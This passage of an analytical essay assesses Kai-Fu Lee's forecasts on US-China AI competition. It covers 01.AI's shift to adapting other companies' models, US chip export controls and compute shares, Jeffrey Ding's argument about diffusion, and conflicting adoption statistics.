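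Lee later explained the decision to 宋 (2026), in *对话李开复*. He said that building base models was a war of resources and that the industry was bound to concentrate. He had asked himself how much money it would take to come first and how likely he was to succeed. He and Sheehan had left chip supply out of their 2018 comparison of the two countries, and seven years later the cost of compute helped push his own company from the race.

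01.AI now adapts other companies' models for business customers. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) reports that it works with DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai's GLM, earns about half its revenue outside China and closed its public model service in September 2026. In October it signed a deal worth hundreds of millions of yuan with state-backed investors in Hangzhou. Chang's *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot* (2026) reports that it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2027. Lee is patterning the company on Palantir, the American firm that sells data and decision-making software to governments and large businesses.

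01.AI's orders came to about 500 million yuan in 2025 and had passed 1.5 billion by May 2026, but its audited revenue for 2025 was only half that year's orders. According to Huxiu's article, customers are buying Lee's reputation, and 01.AI has yet to show it can sell without him.

01.AI's history supports Lee's view that money can be made by applying models other people have built. It also shows that good engineering counts for little in pre-training without a great deal of capital. One company can't settle either point, and some of its rivals did better. Huxiu's article compares 01.AI with five other Chinese start-ups that set out to build large models, four of which were still doing so in July 2026.

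### How Lee's account changed

AI's progress surprised Lee before he adjusted his view of China and the United States. He had once thought general AI was decades away, but in 2023 he told TIME that "by some measures, we've already achieved it".

In May 2024 Lee conceded that China was still waiting for its ChatGPT moment. Americans had had theirs 17 months earlier, he told Rai, and no Chinese chatbot had yet been good enough to bring one about in China. He expected 01.AI to be "steps behind" when GPT-5 arrived.

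He was far more confident in early 2025, in an interview with the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily that 01.AI republished as *人民日报专访李开复*. He recalled the argument of *AI Superpowers*, that Americans invent and the Chinese execute better, and said of generative AI that "the same thing carries over". He credited Americans with inventing "most" of the technology in the English text, but part of it in the Chinese text.

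Lee also said there that China had been "probably easily seven years behind" when ChatGPT came out, and that the gap was now around six months. The seven-year figure can't be right, because seven years before ChatGPT was late 2015, and Google's researchers didn't publish the transformer until 2017. Chinese laboratories were training their own large transformers by 2021. They were far behind, but Lee's figure greatly exaggerates how much they caught up.

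In March 2025 Lee declared that China's moment had come with DeepSeek. He predicted that Chinese model-building would consolidate around DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to TechNode. He also called closed-source development unsustainable. Neither forecast has come true so far. Moonshot AI and Z.ai have since built some of the best Chinese models of 2026, and the American companies with closed models still lead.

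By November 2026 he was more cautious, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*, that Chinese open-weight models were six to 12 months behind. He said it was reasonable to doubt that China could make a breakthrough, because the US was "way ahead on that". So his own estimate of the gap had stopped shrinking after early 2025, and may have grown.

Lee still believes that Americans invent and Chinese companies implement, and he still has faith in Chinese apps and the profit motive. But in these interviews he credits China's progress to thrifty engineering and no longer to its users' data. The data he talks about now are the internal records a business can use to protect itself from competitors. He once forecast that China would lead, and now claims that it follows closely and at lower cost. He also calls generative AI "AI 2.0", which is odd because his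 2018 forecast depended on there being no "deep learning 2.0". If the new era is as different as that name suggests, his condition failed, and he can't simply assume that the old pattern still holds.

Lee's current views suit his business. 01.AI gains when customers believe that Chinese open-weight models are nearly as good as American ones and that the real value lies in adapting them. Good news about Chinese technology also helps Sinovation, which had $3 billion in the sector in 2023, and will help 01.AI's share sale. Admitting that Americans are ahead on breakthroughs does him little harm now that his company has stopped trying to make them.

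## The disputed evidence on chip controls and on who uses AI more

By late 2026 Lee was describing Chinese AI companies as thrifty and close behind their American rivals. American controls on exporting advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China might explain both the thrift and the lag. If they do, Chinese engineers may be as good as Lee thought.

Lee's four ingredients don't include chips, but in a short passage of *AI Superpowers* he called Silicon Valley the clear leader in AI chips and described how Beijing and start-ups such as Horizon Robotics and Cambricon were trying to catch up. He treated chips as one more product for the two countries to compete over. He gave little thought to the chance that Washington would stop Chinese companies from buying them, although Washington had cut the phone maker ZTE off from American components in April 2018, months before the book came out.

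### Four years of export controls

| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred unlicensed sales to China of the best AI chips and the tools for making them |
| October 2023 | Extended the ban to the A800 and H800, slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20, Nvidia's next compliant chip, then agreed that summer to grant them |
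| January 2026 | Opened the way to sales of the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies |

According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Biden administration moved from restricting particular products to restricting the whole process behind China's frontier AI, from chip design to model training. The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened the rules. Its January 2026 decision could give Chinese companies 890,000 H200s, which TIME reported was more than double the number of chips Chinese manufacturers would make that year.

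In April, Epoch AI noted that Chinese customers could generally still rent chips in other countries. The new rule closed this large gap when it took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips rented abroad.

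These dates rule out defending Lee by arguing that the chip controls explain why an American company built such a chatbot first. OpenAI finished training the model behind the first ChatGPT in early 2022, and Chinese companies could buy the same Nvidia chips until that autumn. The controls may still explain why Chinese laboratories have stayed behind since.

### China's share of the world's compute

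According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. In an earlier Epoch AI count, China had 15 percent of the performance of the world's chip clusters in May 2025 and the US had about three-quarters. The earlier count covers clusters and the later one covers chips, so the lower figure doesn't mean that China's share fell.

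Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, although the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median implies that China has about 2 million H100 equivalents in total. This is 12 percent of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world, so the estimates are reasonably consistent.

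Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of compute, at least on paper, after the H20 restrictions interrupted Nvidia's official sales. Worldwide, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The 1 percent figure follows from Epoch AI's estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, for about 99 times as much compute overall.

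Chinese official sources prefer to stress growth. Xinhua, the state news agency, announced in *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) that the country's first home-grown cluster of 100,000 AI processors had entered service. But the number of processors is a poor measure of their computing power. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

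American supporters of the controls argue from the same imbalance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make until 2028 or 2029. It also claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate, because a hundredfold increase from even 1 percent of Nvidia's current output would match all of it.

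### What the shortage does to a laboratory

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, blames China's lag in AI on a shortage of compute. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he told investors in 2026, according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reported that he put the lag at six to 18 months. In a leaked transcript that Huxiu published, he says DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, about a tenth of what the leading American companies have, and that Chinese researchers lag in skill mainly because they get to run fewer experiments. Software produced the transcript from a recording, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it, so the numbers may be wrong.

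Liang was raising money at the time, so he had a reason to emphasize a lack of resources, the problem investors can most easily help with. But he had made much the same complaint in July 2024, two years before DeepSeek's first round of institutional funding. According to TIME, he said then that the problem had never been money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips."

His remark about experiments matters because Chinese chips can already handle a single large training run. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible with a standard approximation:

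training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters for each token and was trained on some 35 trillion tokens, so its training required roughly 10²⁵ calculations. They estimated that 50,000 older Huawei-class chips could do that in about 33 days and judged the claim feasible, although LongCat performs below the leading models.

They then estimated that Kimi K3, Moonshot's much stronger model, needed a little over twice as much computation, assuming it learned from the same amount of text. With 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips, the final training run would take about 49 days. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could theoretically do it in five. The final run may account for only a fifth of a project's compute, because engineers also test designs and train smaller versions first. If one cluster did all this work, the project would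 take about 245 days on the Huawei chips and 25 on Nvidia's. A laboratory with Huawei chips could still build the model, but it could test far fewer ideas in the same time.

### Thrift or necessity

In Quiroz-Gutierrez's interview of November 2026, Lee says that export controls shaped the Chinese strategy of building competitive models with fewer resources, but he calls it a misconception that they are the main reason for it. He says Chinese companies are naturally more frugal. Both claims can be true if companies short of revenue would have economised anyway and the controls made them economise further.

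Lack of money limits many Chinese AI companies. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so most of them couldn't match American spending on chips even if Washington lifted every restriction. Lee's company gave up training its largest models because of the cost. But Chinese buyers also smuggled in hundreds of thousands of chips and rented more abroad, which natural frugality doesn't explain. AI labs with rich parent companies, such as those at ByteDance and Alibaba, would probably buy many more Nvidia chips if they could.

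Other critics of the controls think scarcity helped China. Rakesh Kumar, a professor interviewed in *'I told you so'* (Gordon, 2026), argues that the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry and that Chinese models are now "very, very close" to American ones. When Kimi K3 appeared, Gordon wrote in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026) that the model might undermine the belief that American companies can keep their lead by outspending Chinese ones on compute.

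Chip scarcity probably did encourage efficient designs. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point to features of LongCat that seem to compensate for weak chips, and they think the controls increasingly influence how Chinese companies build models rather than whether they can. But efficiency is unlikely to put Chinese companies ahead, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American laboratories can use them on many more chips.

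The November rule could help settle how much the controls matter. If Chinese laboratories lose their rented chips and fall much further behind over the next year without cutting their budgets, compute is probably the main constraint. If the lag barely changes, Lee's emphasis on engineering and thrift will look more justified. Large H200 sales would test whether more chips narrow the lag, but if both policies were in effect at once, their effects would be hard to separate.

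### Ding's case for diffusion

Implementation can mean building good models cheaply, and DeepSeek's low training costs and Qwen's downloads are evidence that Chinese companies do this well. It can also mean diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy. A country could be good at building models but slow to use them in hospitals, offices and factories.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that diffusion matters more than invention in deciding which country gains most from a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, such as electricity or computing. He says the gains arrive over decades, as ordinary firms reorganise their work. Germany led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial power by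 spreading machine-based production across many industries and training large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many people expected Japan's electronics companies to help it overtake the US, but American firms then made wider use of computers and Japan fell back.

Ding thus agrees with Lee that using technology matters more than inventing it, but he doubts that China is good at using it. In a 2023 article on what he called China's diffusion deficit, he separated the parts of international innovation rankings that measure invention from those that measure adoption, and China did much worse on adoption. Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing, and far fewer universities in China than in the US had the staff to train good AI engineers. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also says that China's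 low rate of cloud adoption makes it harder to deploy AI widely and keep it up to date.

These mostly measure the capacity to adopt AI, and some predate chatbots. A company that can download Qwen needs a cloud provider less than it did in 2020. Assessments of diffusion itself still differ. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future judged that China either trailed or had no clear lead in every area it examined, including diffusion. *How China Caught Up on AI* (Campbell, 2026) suggested that China's bet on real-world adoption might prove decisive.

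### Counting people, firms and factories

The latest adoption figures seem to favour whichever country one prefers, because the people who compiled them counted different things.

| Group | Share using AI | Who counted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| People in China | Over 50% (June 2026) | China Internet Network Information Center, survey reported by state media |
| Working-age people in China | 15.4% (first half of 2025) | Microsoft, mostly from data on Windows devices |
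| Working-age people in the US | 26.3% (first half of 2025); 33.0% (second quarter of 2026) | Microsoft, same method |
| Larger manufacturers in China | Over 30% (June 2026) | China Internet Network Information Center, reported by state media |

The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, found more than 700 million users of generative AI, which it calls just over 50 percent, so it must be dividing by the whole population. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, using Microsoft's own usage data adjusted for each country's mix of devices and internet access. Microsoft's 15.4 percent for China comes from THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), and its latest American figure comes from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*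 (2026).

Microsoft's figure for China is almost certainly too low today. In early 2026 Microsoft did not rank China among its top 25 economies for AI use, which implies that fewer than 30.2 percent of working-age Chinese people, or about 290 million, used generative AI. Yet ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone had over 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). Some of those users are children or pensioners, some may have two accounts, and the city has reason to promote a local company. Still, it would be odd for one app to have more users than Microsoft's estimate implies for the whole country. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China. Windows computers are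 also a poor guide to AI use among people who do most things on a phone.

The Chinese survey has the opposite weakness, since it counts light users along with heavy ones. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (郑, 2026), a state media article, reports that about 76 percent of users ask AI questions, but only 32.5 percent use it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides. This second group is about a sixth of the population. Lee was probably right that Chinese consumers would take up AI readily, but the survey is little help in answering Ding's question of whether firms have changed how they work.

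The figures for firms are worse. Straight Arrow News' *The US is winning the AI race* puts AI adoption among enterprises at 88 percent, with manufacturing behind. That matches a 2025 McKinsey survey, in which 88 percent of respondents worldwide said their organisation used AI in at least one business function, so it isn't an American rate. The US Census Bureau, which also surveys small firms, found in late 2025 that fewer than a fifth of American businesses used AI. Neither figure can be compared with the Chinese figure for manufacturers, which covers only those with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan. State media don't say who answered or what counted as use, and a factory with one AI camera may count the same as one that has rebuilt its production line.

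To settle this dispute, researchers would need to ask random samples of people and firms in both countries the same questions about how often they use AI and for which tasks. Testing Ding's theory would also require evidence on productivity, which may take years to appear. Microsoft ranks the US 21st in the world for AI use, so a lead in building models doesn't guarantee wide adoption at home.

### The four waves at their deadline and now

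Lee's percentages for the four waves have no stated unit, so nobody can check whether China's share of "internet AI" was 60 percent. The direction of each forecast is easier to judge.

| Wave | Forecast for 2023 | Result in 2023 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | 60–40 for China | Defensible | China strong in video feeds, US ahead in chatbots worldwide |
| Business AI | US still ahead | Right | US far ahead |
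| Perception AI | 80–20 for China | Right direction, probably too high abroad | China still uses it more widely |
| Autonomous AI | Even | About right for robotaxis | US ahead in robotaxis, China in robots |

TikTok is the best evidence for Lee's forecast that China would lead in internet AI. Its feed learns what to show from each person's viewing, and this user data helped TikTok much as Lee said it would. The app passed a billion monthly users in 2021, and Meta and YouTube copied its format. But Meta and Google still dominated online advertising outside China in 2023, so a clear Chinese lead is debatable. The forecast has held up less well since then, because chatbots have become a major consumer product and ChatGPT has far more users than Doubao.

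The US kept its lead in business AI, as Lee expected. The best current indicator is the revenue gap that Epoch AI found, though it includes consumer subscriptions and makes China look weaker than it is because Chinese companies charge less. In 2018 Lee thought Chinese companies were behind because they hadn't organised their records, but he now says the reason is that they aren't used to paying for software subscriptions.

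In perception AI, China used face recognition much more widely than the US by 2023, in policing, payments and entry gates. Its lead in exports was smaller. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023), in *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, counted 201 Chinese export deals for face recognition between 2008 and 2021 and 128 American ones. China's 61 percent share of the two countries' deals is closer to the split Lee saw in 2018 than to the one he forecast. The count excludes domestic sales, where China's advantage was greatest.

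Lee's boldest forecast, that China would go from 10 percent to parity with the United States in autonomous AI, held up surprisingly well for robotaxis. Baidu's service gave about 839,000 rides in the last quarter of 2023, while Google's sister company Waymo gave around 700,000 in the whole year. Many of Baidu's cars had safety staff, so the American technology was probably ahead. By late 2025, Waymo was giving roughly 450,000 paid rides a week and Baidu about 250,000.

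China's lead is clearer in robots. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reported that Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54 percent of the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000. But China already installed more than any other country in 2018, and most industrial robots repeat programmed movements with little AI. Humanoid robots are closer to what Lee had in mind. Chinese state media expect the country to produce more than 100,000 of them in 2026, but that forecast doesn't show how many will do useful work.

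Speaking by video link to the TED AI conference in San Francisco on October 21, 2025, Lee updated his assessment of where the US and China each lead. VentureBeat reported that he put the US ahead in research and business customers, and China ahead in robots and, soon, consumer apps. He expected ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to move much faster than Meta and YouTube, again citing their product sense. He attributed China's lead in robots to its low costs, supply chains and willing investors, but said Americans might still have the best research ideas.

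This is close to his 2018 forecast, except that he now sees a Chinese lead in robots where he had predicted an even split in autonomous AI. He says each country is pulling ahead in the field its investors back, which is robots in China and language models in the United States. VentureBeat's account doesn't mention robotaxis, where the American company Waymo has done better than his division would suggest.
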